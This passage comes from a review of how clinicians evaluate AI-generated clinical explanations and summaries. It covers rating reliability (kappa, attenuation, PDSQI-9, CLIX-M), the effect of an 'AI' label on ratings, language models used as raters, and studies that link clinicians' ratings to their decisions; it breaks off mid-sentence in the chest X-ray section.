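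The cardiologists also saw only a description of symptoms and the model's label, high or low risk, with no explanation for the label. The experiment used 20 synthetic descriptions, and the paper marks its accuracy figures as "simulated results". The 4.3 is therefore weak evidence even about the labels, and no evidence about AI-generated risk factors.

Some researchers ask clinicians for a preference instead of a score. Wang, Vinh and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Graph Augmented Large Language Models for Disease Prediction*, trained a language model to predict which diseases a patient would have at the next hospital visit. The explanations used in training followed links in a medical knowledge graph, a database of relations between diseases, genes, drugs and symptoms. For 115 cases, a medical professor and an MD/PhD student compared the trained model's explanations with those of the same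 model before training. They preferred the trained model's explanations in 96.5% of cases for clarity, 94.8% for relevance and 98.3% for correctness.

The raters knew what had happened to the patient, though not which model had produced which explanation. On the test data, the untrained model predicted correctly 47% of the time and the trained model 85%, so in at least 38% of cases only the trained model was right. A rater who has just read the outcome will naturally find the reasoning behind a wrong prediction less sound, but a doctor using the system would not know the outcome.

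The choice of comparison model matters too. Wang and colleagues had another version of the model, trained without the knowledge graph, that made slightly more correct predictions (86%). A comparison with that version would have shown whether the graph improved the explanations or whether any training would have improved them. The training explanations were also written by GPT-4o, whose prompt included the correct answer and instructions to reason as if the answer were unknown. The trained model therefore learned from justifications of known answers. These may well read better to a clinician, but that is evidence that they are plausible, not that they accurately describe how the model reaches its predictions.

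### Opinions of SHAP explanations

Surveys about SHAP explanations tend to cover trust and understanding more than individual risk factors. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* (Khalid, Hussain and colleagues, 2026), software classifies single heartbeats from a wearable monitor, and a language model turns the SHAP values into a short report. Twelve cardiologists read a set of these reports. Eleven agreed that the reports increased their trust in the prediction, nine said they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid, and seven thought it provided new clinical insights.

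The last figure is a little surprising, because the features with the most influence on the model were ones that a cardiologist would look at first, according to the paper: the width of the main spike in the heartbeat, the time to the next beat and the height of the wave that follows. The increase in trust is also hard to interpret, because both reports reproduced in the paper explain correct predictions. The model's most frequent mistake was to confuse two kinds of premature beat, which it did 6.4% of the time. A report giving reasons for one of those mistakes would have been a better test, because more trust in it would have been a bad result.

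Algeffari, Alhasson and Alharbi (2026), in *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, come closer to measuring specialist alignment. They applied SHAP to a model that classifies whether patients' diabetes is in remission after weight-loss surgery, and five clinicians at one institution rated the explanations on seven items. Average scores for the items ranged from 3.60 to 4.60 out of 5. The clinicians gave the highest scores to how well the leading factors (weight regain, body mass index and HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar) fitted clinical experience, and the lowest to how easily they could read the summary plot.

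HbA1c fits clinical experience because doctors define remission partly as an HbA1c below 6.5%, but this also means that a model given the patient's current HbA1c as an input already has part of the answer. When the researchers removed the variables measured at the same time as remission, the model's AUC, a measure of how well it separates patients in remission from those who are not, fell from 0.889 to 0.760. They acknowledge that such factors may owe their importance to this overlap. The list could therefore be of little help to a patient deciding whether to have surgery, despite the clinicians' high score.

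One endocrinologist on the panel warned that colleagues without training in data science might mistake a large SHAP value for a large clinical effect. The paper's own account of one patient shows how easily people can read a wrong explanation into a bar on a chart. It describes an HbA1c of 5.5% as persisting high blood sugar, although this is well below the 6.5% limit.

### Comparing the AI with clinicians

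A mean score is hard to interpret without knowing how the same raters would score a competent colleague's answers. *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Counseling for Continuous Glucose Monitoring in Diabetes* (Guo, Lai and colleagues, 2026) provides that comparison. Six senior UK diabetes clinicians and a GPT-5.1-based system with access to guidelines answered the same patquestions from patients about 12 sets of glucose readings. Three of the clinicians then rated each answer without being told its source, giving 864 ratings of 288 answers.

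Raters gave the AI's answers an average of 4.37 out of 5 and the clinicians' answers 3.58. The largest differences were in empathy (1.06 points) and actionability (0.99). Raters flagged a major safety concern three times for each source, or in 0.7% of that source's ratings.

These answers were explanations for patients, not reasons for a prediction, but the comparison helps interpret ratings from other panels. Senior specialists gave each other's answers less than 4 on average, so a 4.3 for an AI system elsewhere may reflect fluent, complete prose as much as clinical judgment. The design also makes it harder for raters to score an answer higher or lower because an AI wrote it, although they could still guess, and the researchers recorded their guesses.

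### Grading errors by clinical significance

An error rate counts a wrong date and a wrong diagnosis equally. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) also assessed the possible consequences of each error. They tested language models that a hospital can run on its own computers, using 1,664 factual questions about 183 patients who had been screened for, diagnosed with or treated for breast cancer. The questions included which breast was affected and whether the patient had been treated before surgery.

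The best model was right 95.3% of the time according to an automatic grader, which flagged 78 answers as wrong. An oncologist then reviewed the 78 with the patient's record but without the reference answers, and sorted them into three groups:

- 48 contained a clinically significant error, one with the potential to influence diagnostic reasoning, treatment or management.
- 15 contained a clinically insignificant error, unlikely to affect judgment or care.
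- 15 were correct after all.

About three-quarters of the real errors were significant, and these significant errors made up 2.9% of all answers. That figure counts only errors in answers that the automatic grader flagged, and it depends on one oncologist, who had also written the reference answers.

For the woman with the new hip, the false claim about a clot would be graded significant because it raises her Wells score above the threshold for "PE likely", while a wrong year for her cataract operation would be insignificant. But the grade describes what an error could do, much as "Very Useful" describes what a true statement could do. The same false claim would make no difference for a patient whose doctor had already decided to order the scan.

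The Finnish study also found that some errors depend on how the question is worded. In 16 cases, the model answered one version of a question correctly and made a clinically significant error on another version with the same meaning. A clinician asks the question once and sees only one of the two answers.

Checking statements against records takes a lot of work, which helps explain why most panels are small. The radiologists in the 2023 study spent about 16 hours on it. For *VeriFact* (2025), 25 clinicians spent 1,618 hours on 13,290 statements, with three clinicians judging each one, or nearly two and a half minutes per judgment. They marked each statement as supported, not supported or not addressed by the patient's record, and most of their disagreements involved the last two labels. A study this large measures how well statements match the record far more precisely than a small panel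 can, but its labels do not separate harmful errors from trivial ones.

### What a panel can find, and what it will miss

Clinicians who have the patient's record open can identify false statements and irrelevant items. A few cases are enough to reveal a gross failure, such as the ungrounded advice for patients with heart failure, but detecting rarer errors takes larger samples. If 2.9% of outputs contain a clinically significant error, as in the Finnish study, a panel that reads 10 outputs has a 75% chance of seeing no such errors. The chance is 56% with 20 outputs and about 3% with 115.

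Omissions are harder to find than false statements, because the rater has to know what should have been on the list. In *MedCaseAgent* (2026), five clinical experts scored reports on 10 hospital cases for omissions, factuality, coherence and citation accuracy. In *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), clinicians rated how complete an account of a rare disease was compared with a specialist's mental model of it, so they rated specialist alignment fairly directly.

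Both of these studies also tested whether a language model could do the rating instead, which would remove the limit on sample size. *MedCaseAgent* supports using model judges for large comparisons, with clinicians as a complement, but it counted a model and a clinician as agreeing if their scores were within two points on a 10-point scale, a generous threshold. In *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI*, model judges were moderately good at detecting whether an answer gave specific ages and time frames, but their scores for completeness were almost unrelated to the clinicians'. Similarly, when Ahsan and colleagues counted weakly correlated evidence as useless, their automatic evaluator agreed less well with the radiologists. Models can apparently check whether a fact is present more easily than whether a specialist would care about it.

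Neither kind of judge reads the output as a working doctor would. The radiologists checked every snippet because that was their task. The doctor in the emergency department, who has a breathless patient and a list of four risk factors, may never open the 2021 letter. When a panel catches an error, the developer can try to fix it but doesn't learn how many users would have caught it. The panel's ratings also don't show whether the output improves decisions, because the clinicians on the panel don't make any.

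### Conclusions the authors draw

Some authors nevertheless infer benefit from ratings. Khalid and colleagues write that the cardiologists' trust "translated into practical utility" because nine of the 12 would be comfortable using the system, but this shows only willingness to use it. A note with the survey results more carefully describes them as formative feedback that does not amount to prospective clinical validation. Yang and colleagues treat the score of 4.3 as strong agreement between the model and experts, and suggest that such systems might help non-specialists identify patients at risk, although no non-specialists took part in the study.

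Yu and colleagues conclude more cautiously that their system is suited to explaining risk but that its forward-looking advice needs further development. The scores roughly support this conclusion.

Other researchers do not infer from their ratings that the AI improves decisions. Saukkoriipi and colleagues state that they did not evaluate the effect on clinical decision-making, although they graded each error by its potential to influence it. Guo, Lai and colleagues say that their ratings do not establish that the system is suitable for unsupervised use, and they call for tests in clinical workflows. Algeffari and colleagues describe their clinicians' favourable opinions as "hypothetical willingness rather than evidence of clinical benefit". Before anyone uses the model in practice, they want a study of whether decisions made with it lead to better patient outcomes than standard care.

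## How reliable the ratings are

A panel's average score is useful only if another panel of similar clinicians would have given roughly the same score. Reliability is the extent to which differences in scores reflect real differences between the outputs rather than differences between raters or chance. Unreliable ratings cannot predict decisions well because they barely predict what the next rater will say, though even reliable ratings can measure the wrong thing.

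### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

Suppose two doctors each accept or reject the same 100 AI-generated lists of risk factors. Both accept the same 94 lists, and each rejects three that the other accepts. Their raw agreement is high, at 94%, even though they never reject the same list.

However, each doctor accepts 97 lists out of 100, so they would agree on most of them even if they picked their three rejects by drawing lots. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between two raters, corrects for this:

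**kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)**

Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. By chance, these doctors would both accept 94.09% of the lists (0.97 × 0.97) and both reject 0.09% (0.03 × 0.03). Chance agreement is therefore 94.18%, slightly more than the 94% observed, and kappa is −0.0018 ÷ 0.0582, or about −0.03.

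Statisticians call this combination of high agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox. It arises when one answer is rare. If the doctors had both accepted 47 lists, both rejected 47 and disagreed about the other six, they would still agree on 94%, but kappa would be 0.88.

Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026) encountered the paradox in *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*. GPT-5.2 had labeled health questions from public benchmarks, for example by how risky each question was, and two physicians scored from 1 to 5 how reasonable the labels were. The researchers deliberately made the sample hard by including questions that GPT-5.2 and a second model had labeled differently, which made up half of the 80. The average scores were still between 4.84 and 4.90, and both physicians gave a 4 or 5 in about 94% of cases, yet kappa was between 0.00 and 0.18.

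Rajkomar and colleagues attribute the low kappa to the skewed scores, which certainly explain part of it. They also describe the few disagreements as borderline, such as a 3 against a 4, but their figures don't fit that description. For the risk labels, both physicians gave a 4 or 5 in 60 of 64 cases, and their scores were within a point of each other in 60 of 64, so in the other four cases they differed by at least two points.

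The 94% is some reassurance to a developer who wants to know whether the outputs are mostly acceptable. But the kappa should worry a developer who wants to find the bad ones, because she would fix three lists based on the first doctor's report and three different lists based on the second's. It should also worry researchers who want to link ratings to decisions, since they need ratings that separate better outputs from worse ones.

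Many studies report only the percentage of agreement. In *MedCaseAgent*, at least two reviewers checked whether each of 632 cases was faithful to a published report. They agreed 94% of the time before discussing their differences, and eventually excluded 30 cases. Kappa would be roughly 0.58 if both reviewers had independently rejected all 30, but about −0.03, as in the invented example, if they had never rejected the same case.

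### How noise hides a link with decisions

Researchers can test whether ratings predict decisions by correlating the two, but a correlation is hard to detect when scores bunch near the top of the scale. It can't be calculated at all when the scores don't vary. In *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI*, one rater, a medical informatician, scored 36 answers on five scales and gave every answer the same score on four of them. More often, a panel sees only decent outputs and gives them 4s and 5s. Researchers then can't tell from those ratings whether doctors make worse decisions with outputs that deserve a 2.

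Random noise weakens the correlation too. The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out by how much in 1904:

**observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the ratings × reliability of the decision measure)**

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores, from 0 to 1, that comes from real differences between the things scored. Suppose the true correlation between the usefulness of an output and the quality of decisions is 0.5. The ratings have a reliability of 0.4. The measure of decisions has a reliability of 0.7, because each doctor decides each case only once and might have decided differently on another day. The researchers would observe a correlation of about 0.26, which is 0.5 multiplied by the square root of 0.4 × 0.7.

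Unreliable ratings make the correlation between ratings and decisions look weaker than it is. This is called attenuation, and it means studies need many more cases. Researchers need about 29 cases for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5, but about 110 for one of 0.26. A study of 20 cases that finds no link between ratings and decisions is therefore weak evidence that there isn't one.

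Averaging ratings from several clinicians makes them more reliable. If one clinician's ratings have a reliability of 0.4, the average of five clinicians' ratings has a reliability of about 0.77, and the observed correlation rises to about 0.37.

Researchers can also use the formula in reverse to estimate the true correlation from the observed one, but this works only if the errors in the two measures are unrelated. When the same doctor rates the output and makes the decision, general confidence may both raise her rating and lead her to follow the advice, which can raise the observed correlation instead of lowering it. The corrected figure also describes a rating without noise, which no hospital has, so a hospital choosing between systems based on its actual panel's ratings has to use the uncorrected 0.26.

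The reliability figure may itself be very uncertain. In *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery*, 15 surgeons made 150 comparisons of hospital summaries. Agreement was moderate on most of the five scales, but the lower ends of the confidence intervals were between 0.25 and 0.34 on four of them. Correctness averaged 3.56 out of 5, which is acceptable by the study's standard, but the surgeons gave 35 scores of 1 or 2, most of them in cases where the dates appeared to be wrong.

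### PDSQI-9, a scale for summaries of records

Researchers can improve reliability by defining each item precisely and training the raters. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) describes a thorough attempt to do this with the PDSQI-9, an instrument for rating AI summaries of a patient's earlier notes. Its developers adapted it from a scale for physician-written notes and added items for problems such as missing citations. Nine people, including physicians, data scientists and software developers, settled the wording over three rounds.

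Eight of the nine items below have agreement statistics. The ninth, stigmatizing language, is a yes-or-no question.

| Item | What the summary should be | Agreement between single raters | Reliability of the five-rater average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited | Backed by appropriate citations | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Succinct | Brief and without repetition | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| Thorough | Complete on all pertinent issues | 0.42 | 0.79 |
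| Organized | Structured so that the clinical course is clear | 0.40 | 0.79 |
| Accurate | Free of incorrect information | 0.39 | 0.79 |
| Useful | Relevant and valuable | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Synthesized | A sign of understanding that helps in planning care | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Comprehensible | Clear and unambiguous | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Stigmatizing | Free of stigmatizing language | – | – |

The middle column is Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but can handle several raters and graded scales. The last column is an intraclass correlation for the average of the raters. Over the whole instrument, alpha is 0.575, which the study calls moderate, and the intraclass correlation is 0.867, which it calls strong. They differ mostly because an average of five raters' scores is more reliable than one rater's score. A reliability of 0.867 for the average of five raters corresponds to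 about 0.57 for one rater, so a hospital that asks a single physician to score its summaries should expect the lower figure.

Physicians agreed most on whether citations were present and whether the text was short, which anyone can see on the page. They agreed much less on usefulness, where agreement was 0.35, close to the 0.4 in the attenuation example.

To validate the instrument, the researchers produced summaries for 200 patients with GPT-4o and two smaller models. They told the models to make mistakes in many of the summaries, such as inventing facts or leaving things out, so that quality would vary. Seven physicians completed 779 evaluations after a training session and practice cases. Each evaluation took about ten minutes, including the time to read the notes.

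The instrument passed several tests. Physicians scored the best summaries well above the worst, and summaries of longer notes got lower scores for brevity, organization and thoroughness, as the researchers expected. But physicians disagreed more about thoroughness when the notes were long, which is when doctors most need a summary.

The planted mistakes probably make the reliability figures higher than they would be in a hospital. Agreeing that an invented history is worse than a correct one is easier than agreeing on which of two competent summaries is better. If a hospital tests only finished products of similar quality, the real differences between them are smaller but the noise in the ratings is the same, so reliability falls.

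The median accuracy score was 5 out of 5, even though models had been instructed to make mistakes. The models may have often ignored that instruction, or the physicians may have missed some of the mistakes. The scores alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

The researchers also used factor analysis, a method for finding which items rise and fall together. They settled on four factors, which together explained 58% of the variation in scores:

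- The largest factor combined being cited, useful, organized and succinct.
- Comprehensibility, accuracy and thoroughness each formed a factor of their own.
- The item on synthesis fitted none of them well.

A summary's usefulness score correlated most strongly with its organization, brevity and citations, and less strongly with its accuracy. This is a reason to doubt that a usefulness score can replace checking the summary against the record, because a busy physician may find a well-organized summary useful even if parts of it are false.

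The validation tests show that trained physicians can apply the scale fairly consistently and that the scale separates good summaries from deliberately bad ones. None of the tests involved a decision about a patient, so they don't show whether doctors treat patients better after reading higher-scoring summaries.

### CLIX-M, a checklist for explanations

CLIX-M, the checklist by Brankovic and colleagues, is more relevant to AI-generated risk factors because it covers explanations of predictions. It has 14 items in four categories. One covers the purpose of the explanation, and five cover the model, including its biases and the limits of the explanation method. Another five, labelled "decision attributes", cover matters such as whether the explanation is correct and whether different methods produce the same one, but they don't measure clinicians' decisions.

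Clinicians score only the remaining three items, the clinical attributes, each on a four-point scale:

- **Domain relevance**, from "very irrelevant" to "very relevant", is whether the explanation is pertinent to the clinical task.
- **Coherence**, from "very incoherent" to "very coherent", is whether it fits medical knowledge and the way clinicians reason about such a case.
- **Actionability**, from "not actionable" to "highly actionable", is whether it helps the clinician take a safe and informed action.

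The scales have no midpoint, so raters can't give a neutral answer. Brankovic and colleagues advise developers to ask several experts, because expert reasoning varies, and to report how many chose each category. They let developers decide what rating is good enough, because that depends on the purpose of the explanation.

They advise against adding the three scores together because high scores can hide a low one. For example, a risk factor scored 4 for relevance, 4 for coherence and 1 for actionability gets the same total as one scored 3, 3 and 3, although only the second gives the doctor something to do. For the woman with the new hip, the operation might well get the first set of scores. PDSQI-9 has a similar weakness if a hospital reports only its average, because good organization can then offset a false statement.

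CLIX-M is at an earlier stage than PDSQI-9. Brankovic and colleagues based it on interviews and published research, call it provisional, and want a panel of experts to refine it. Their hypothetical applications of it don't test whether explanations with higher scores lead to better decisions. The actionability scale is the most closely related to decisions, but its top score is still a prediction, like the grade "Very Useful" in the radiologists' study.

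### The label on the output

Even with careful definitions, factors outside the text can influence ratings. In *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist* (Maslej, Kloiber and colleagues, 2023), 83 psychiatrists and residents read notes from four visits by a fictional patient with depression. After each note, they saw a short summary and a treatment recommendation. The researchers told about half of the participants, chosen at random, that AI had produced these, and told the rest that the patient's own psychiatrist had written them. Both groups saw the same text. The summary was good for two of the visits, and for the other two it left out important details or included irrelevant ones. The recommendation was also right for two visits and wrong for two.

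| Average score out of 5 | Labelled as AI | Labelled as psychiatrist | Incorrect content | Correct content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 3.07 | 3.48 | 2.95 | 3.60 |
| Recommendation | 2.44 | 2.73 | 1.80 | 3.37 |

Labelling a summary as a colleague's work raised psychiatrists' scores for it by 0.41 points, nearly two-thirds of the 0.65 points gained by making the summary correct. For recommendations, the content mattered far more than the label. The label made a clear difference only when the recommendation was right (3.61 against 3.13), and wrong recommendations scored badly under either label.

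The label had a large effect on how useful the psychiatrists found the summary and how confident they would feel using it. It had a smaller effect on their ratings of accuracy, and no statistically significant effect on their ratings of whether the summary contained the important information. Maslej and colleagues suggest that raters had to go back to the full note to answer the last two questions, but could answer the others from a general impression. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. If it is right, questions that require raters to check the source text are more reliable than the questions about usefulness that developers prefer to ask.

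Raters may have had a good reason to prefer the human label, because the supposed author had treated the patient and they could reasonably expect that person to know things that are not in the notes. They may also have been reluctant to criticize a colleague. To test this, Maslej and colleagues compared residents, who might feel more of this pressure, with established psychiatrists, and found no difference. Attitudes to AI may have changed since 2023, so the label might now have a smaller or even opposite effect, but when a panel knows it is rating AI, its ratings still partly reflect its opinion of AI.

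Maslej and colleagues did not record treatment decisions, but they cite an earlier experiment in which psychiatrists rated wrong drug recommendations as less useful yet chose treatments less accurately after seeing them. In another experiment, which used X-rays, almost a third of radiologists always followed incorrect advice, regardless of how it was labelled.

### The rater's professional role

The evidence is mixed on whether specialists and trainees want different things from the same output. In the PDSQI-9 study, junior and senior physicians' scores for 48 summaries did not differ detectably.

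*The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* found a larger difference in a much smaller group. Three neurologists scored AI answers about rare nerve and muscle diseases without knowing which of two systems had produced them. Only one system linked its claims to published papers. On a five-point scale for how easily a reader could verify the answer, the two senior neurologists scored that system 1.65 and 1.30 points higher than the other, while the third, a first-year trainee, scored it only 0.67 points higher.

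The trainee had marked answers down for citing facts that every specialist knows. A general practitioner who has never seen the disease might find the same citations useful. We can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference comes from seniority, because there was only one trainee, who also scored both systems' answers to each question, while the senior neurologists saw one answer per question.

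The two senior neurologists did not always agree either. On 11 answers that both had scored, their verifiability scores correlated at 0.79, but their scores for whether a non-specialist could safely act on the answer correlated at −0.09, so one neurologist's score was no help in predicting the other's. They apparently had different ideas of what a non-specialist can manage without supervision. Defining the item more precisely might help, but adding raters would only average answers to two different questions.

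### Language models as raters

*The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* used three language models released in 2024, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3 Haiku, to score answers. The table shows how closely the models' average scores correlated with the neurologists' scores and, where available, how closely the two senior neurologists' scores correlated with each other.

| Quality scored | Models and a panel including the trainee (71–72 answers) | Models and the two senior neurologists (46–47 scored cases) | The two senior neurologists (11 answers) |
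|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Actionability | 0.24 | 0.61 | – |
| Precision about timing | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Safety for non-specialists | 0.27 | 0.20 | −0.09 |
| Completeness | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.34 |

The study concludes that models cannot replace clinicians, based on the low correlations in the first column (0.12 to 0.39). But with a different set of clinicians and cases, the correlation for verifiability rose from 0.25 to 0.73. The trainee alone scored half of the answers in the first column, so those figures depend heavily on one person's judgment. No model could have agreed with both senior neurologists where they disagreed with each other, as they did on safety.

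However, the models judged verifiability poorly without a report on which citations existed and whether they concerned the right disease. They had this report when they produced the scores in the table. Without it, they gave the answers with traceable citations 4.59 out of 5 for verifiability and the answers without them 4.34, apparently because they were scoring whether the text looked well referenced. With the report, the score for the answers without traceable citations fell to 1.38.

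The report also raised the models' agreement with one another on verifiability from an alpha of −0.09 to 0.89. But their correlation with the clinicians in the first column did not improve (it was 0.30 before and 0.25 after), so raters can become much more consistent without getting closer to the opinion they are supposed to reproduce.

Other studies report closer agreement. In *Beyond the Individual* (2026), physicians and a language model scored 150 clinical intake notes from one dataset, and their scores had correlations from 0.66 to 0.86, depending on the scale. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found correlations between language models' and experts' scores from 0.40 to 0.94 across 13 studies, with a median of 0.69.

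*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) makes the fairest comparison because it also measured how well clinicians reproduce each other's scores. The correlation between a group of language models' scores and the original expert panels' scores was 0.68 for diagnosis and 0.66 for quality of reasoning. When new panels of human experts rescored 30 of the cases, their correlation with the original panels was 0.40 for diagnosis and 0.31 for reasoning. With so few cases, the true value for diagnosis could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.66. Still, the result suggests that a model with a modest correlation may be doing as well as a second group of doctors would.

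Some studies of model raters report percentage agreement, which raises the problem with kappa again. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) cites an evaluation of answers to 270 medical questions in which models and humans agreed 68% to 99% of the time, depending on the safety question. If unsafe answers were rare, a model that approved every answer could have scored near the top of that range.

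A high correlation shows that two raters put the outputs in a similar order, but they may still use very different parts of the scale. In the comparison with the senior neurologists, the language models rated the answers' completeness 4.44 on average, while the neurologists rated it 3.38. A hospital that required an average of 4 would have approved the system based on the models' scores but rejected it based on the neurologists' scores.

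## Studies that record both a clinician's rating and decision

When the same clinician rates an AI system's output and decides about the patient, researchers can check whether the output she rates highly also leads her to the right decision. Few studies collect both. These differ in what clinicians rate and in whether anyone knows the right decision. If no one does, researchers can only test whether highly rated output persuades clinicians.

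### An early test in intensive care

McInerney and colleagues designed their intensive care system to estimate a patient's risk of cancer, pneumonia and pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs). Its language model, Flan-T5, uses Ahsan and colleagues' method to search each note for these conditions and for risk factors that a clinician listed, such as trouble swallowing, which can lead to pneumonia.

Each snippet of evidence gets a score for each of the three conditions. The score is how much the snippet alone would change the log odds of the condition, so zero means no change. The system ranks snippets by the average of their squared scores. Squaring favours a snippet that bears strongly on one condition over one that bears weakly on all three. For example, a snippet with scores of 2, 0 and 0 gets 1.33, while one with scores of 1, 1 and 1 gets 1.

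Four clinicians, all co-authors of the paper, tried the system on 24 patients. A clinician spent about three minutes with a patient's record and then judged each condition unlikely, somewhat likely or very likely. She then saw the AI's risk estimates and its evidence, one snippet at a time. She rated how useful each snippet was and reported whether she remembered seeing the information in the record. After two snippets she could ask for more, up to ten. Finally, she reported whether any of the evidence had changed her initial judgments.

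The researchers compared the full system with two simpler versions. One kept the language model's evidence but ranked it by the model's confidence in its own wording. The other used the risk scores to rank ordinary sentences from the notes. Up to three clinicians saw each patient, each using a different version, for a total of 58 readings.

| Version | Snippets rated | Rated useful or very useful | Changes of mind | Changes towards a diagnosis in later notes |
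|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 53 | 37.8% | 2 | 0 |
| Language model's evidence, ranked by confidence | 55 | 24.2% | 2 | 2 |
| Sentences from the notes, ranked by risk score | 56 | 25.6% | 3 | 0 |

The percentages are averages of the four clinicians' own percentages, so a clinician who rated few snippets counts as much as one who rated many. One clinician rated only six confidence-ranked snippets and found half of them useful. Weighting every snippet equally gives 38%, 18% and 23%, and widens the full system's lead over the confidence ranking.

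Clinicians changed their minds seven times in 58 readings. Two of these changes were towards a diagnosis that appeared in the patient's later notes, and both came from the version with the lowest share of evidence rated useful. In one, a clinician raised pulmonary edema from unlikely to somewhat likely after reading about an abnormal heart rhythm. With so few changes, the difference between versions could easily be chance, and it does not show that lower-rated evidence is better. The ratings could not have separated these two changes from the other five, because the clinician rated the decisive snippet useful or very useful in all seven cases.

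The labels used to judge whether clinicians were right are also unreliable. The researchers had the language model extract confident diagnoses from each patient's later notes, and clinicians who checked these labels found roughly 80% or more of them correct. The absence of a label is weaker evidence that a patient did not have a condition. One clinician raised cancer from unlikely to very likely after reading that the patient had a history of chronic lymphocytic leukemia, which is a cancer. This change counts against the system because the model extracted no cancer diagnosis from the later notes. Another clinician did the same after reading about a skin cancer. McInerney and colleagues conclude that the evidence might help clinicians miss fewer conditions but lead to more false alarms, though some of these apparent false alarms may have been correct.

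The hallucinations are more worrying. A clinician later compared the original notes with 42 snippets that the language model had put in its own words, and found five wholly or partly hallucinated. The raters had marked three of the five as useful: the colon lesion that was no longer there, a history of heart failure that the note did not mention, and the removal of a "brain tumor" that was really a growth on the pituitary gland. All three were among the full system's 20 snippets rated useful or very useful.

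The raters also said they remembered seeing all three statements in the record. The researchers suggest that the statements may have been true of the patient at some other time. Still, clinicians who had just read the record gave good ratings to false statements about it. The radiologists in the 2023 panel would have had a better chance of catching them because they had to open the note behind every snippet.

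### An endocrinologist who never changed an answer

A smaller case review used the same before-and-after design. Chaturvedi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing*, built a system called REVEAL to predict whether a patient will soon be diagnosed with type 2 diabetes. A language model reads the patient's last two notes and writes ten predictions, each with an explanation. A smaller model scores each prediction's credibility, and the system takes a majority vote among the highest-scoring ones. On test patients from one hospital, half of whom were later diagnosed, it was right about 65% of the time.

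A senior endocrinologist read the same notes for a few of these patients, judged their risk, then read REVEAL's explanations and judged it again. The second judgment always matched the first. Chaturvedi and colleagues take this as a sign that the explanations do not exert "undue persuasive influence".

The four cases printed in the paper offer limited support for that. In two, the endocrinologist and the AI already agreed, so the explanation gave no reason to change. In the other two they disagreed, and the AI was wrong both times. For a 40-year-old woman, REVEAL predicted diabetes partly because of a raised muscle enzyme and a cough. The endocrinologist agreed that her risk was increasing but not that it was high, and noticed that the explanation had presented a glucose reading as evidence of high blood fats. For a man with a body mass index (BMI) of 55.7, REVEAL predicted no diabetes because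 his blood sugar was normal, and the endocrinologist objected that it had given too little weight to his severe obesity.

The endocrinologist therefore resisted wrong advice in two cases out of two. None of the four cases tests whether the endocrinologist would adopt correct advice, because the AI made the same mistake in the only case the endocrinologist got wrong. The explanation in that case called a BMI of 33.4 class 2 obesity, although class 2 starts at 35, and the endocrinologist's published comment does not mention the error. This is only one short comment, but doctors may well read an explanation less critically when they already agree with it.

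### Ratings and drug doses in sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that can cause dangerously low blood pressure. Doctors treat it with fluid and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels, but disagree about how much of each to give. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues showed 86 intensive care doctors a series of patient cases on a screen and asked them to choose both doses for the next hour.

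Each doctor treated 16 patients, the first four for practice. For each of the other 12, the screen showed the patient's data either alone or with the doses other doctors had given to similar patients, an AI's recommended doses, or the AI's recommended doses and an explanation. Every doctor worked under all four conditions, and different doctors saw the same patient under different conditions. The researchers could therefore measure how much each kind of information shifted the dose.

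The AI's recommendation changed the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml an hour without an explanation and 85 ml an hour with one. The vasopressor dose changed by the same amount either way. Adding an explanation therefore had no measurable effect beyond that of the recommendation.

After the experiment, the doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations from 1 to 5. Senior doctors gave them 1.97 on average and doctors in training 2.22. Neither a doctor's rating nor her general attitude to AI correlated with how close her doses were to the AI's when she had an explanation.

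Nagendran and colleagues conclude that self-reports are doubtful as a measure of explanations. Their result does undermine the idea that doctors who praise an explanation act on it, but the test was weak. Each doctor gave a single rating for all the explanations together, so a doctor who found one helpful and another absurd had to average them. If the 12 patients were divided evenly, each doctor saw only about three explanations, and such noisy measurements would hide a modest correlation. The test also relied on how close each doctor's dose was to the AI's, which measures whether they agreed but not whether the AI influenced the doctor.

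As a group, though, the doctors judged the explanations fairly accurately. They rated them as not very useful, and the explanations had almost no effect on the doses they chose. The ratings did not predict which individual doctors would follow the AI, but that is harder to predict.

The explanation itself may be part of the problem. The AI sorted patients into 750 groups and recommended doses for each group, and the explanation listed the five measurements on which the patient was closest to her group's average. This list shows why the patient belongs in the group, but not why the dose suits that group. Several doctors also commented that the listed measurements did not seem physiologically plausible.

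Even if the doctors who rated the explanations higher had moved closer to the AI's doses, that would not have shown that ratings predict good decisions. Nobody knows the right dose for these patients, so moving closer to the AI's dose could have helped or harmed them.

### Ratings and diagnoses on chest X-rays

Two experiments with chest X-rays avoid this difficulty, because a panel of radiologists had determined the correct diagnoses in advance. In the first, *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), 138 radiologists and 127 physicians from internal and emergency medicine each reviewed eight cases. Each case came with a suggested diagnosis and the findings behind it. The suggestion was right in six cases and wrong in two, which were chosen at random for each participant. People had written all the advice, but half of the participants were told that it came from an AI and the other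 half that it came from an experienced radiologist.

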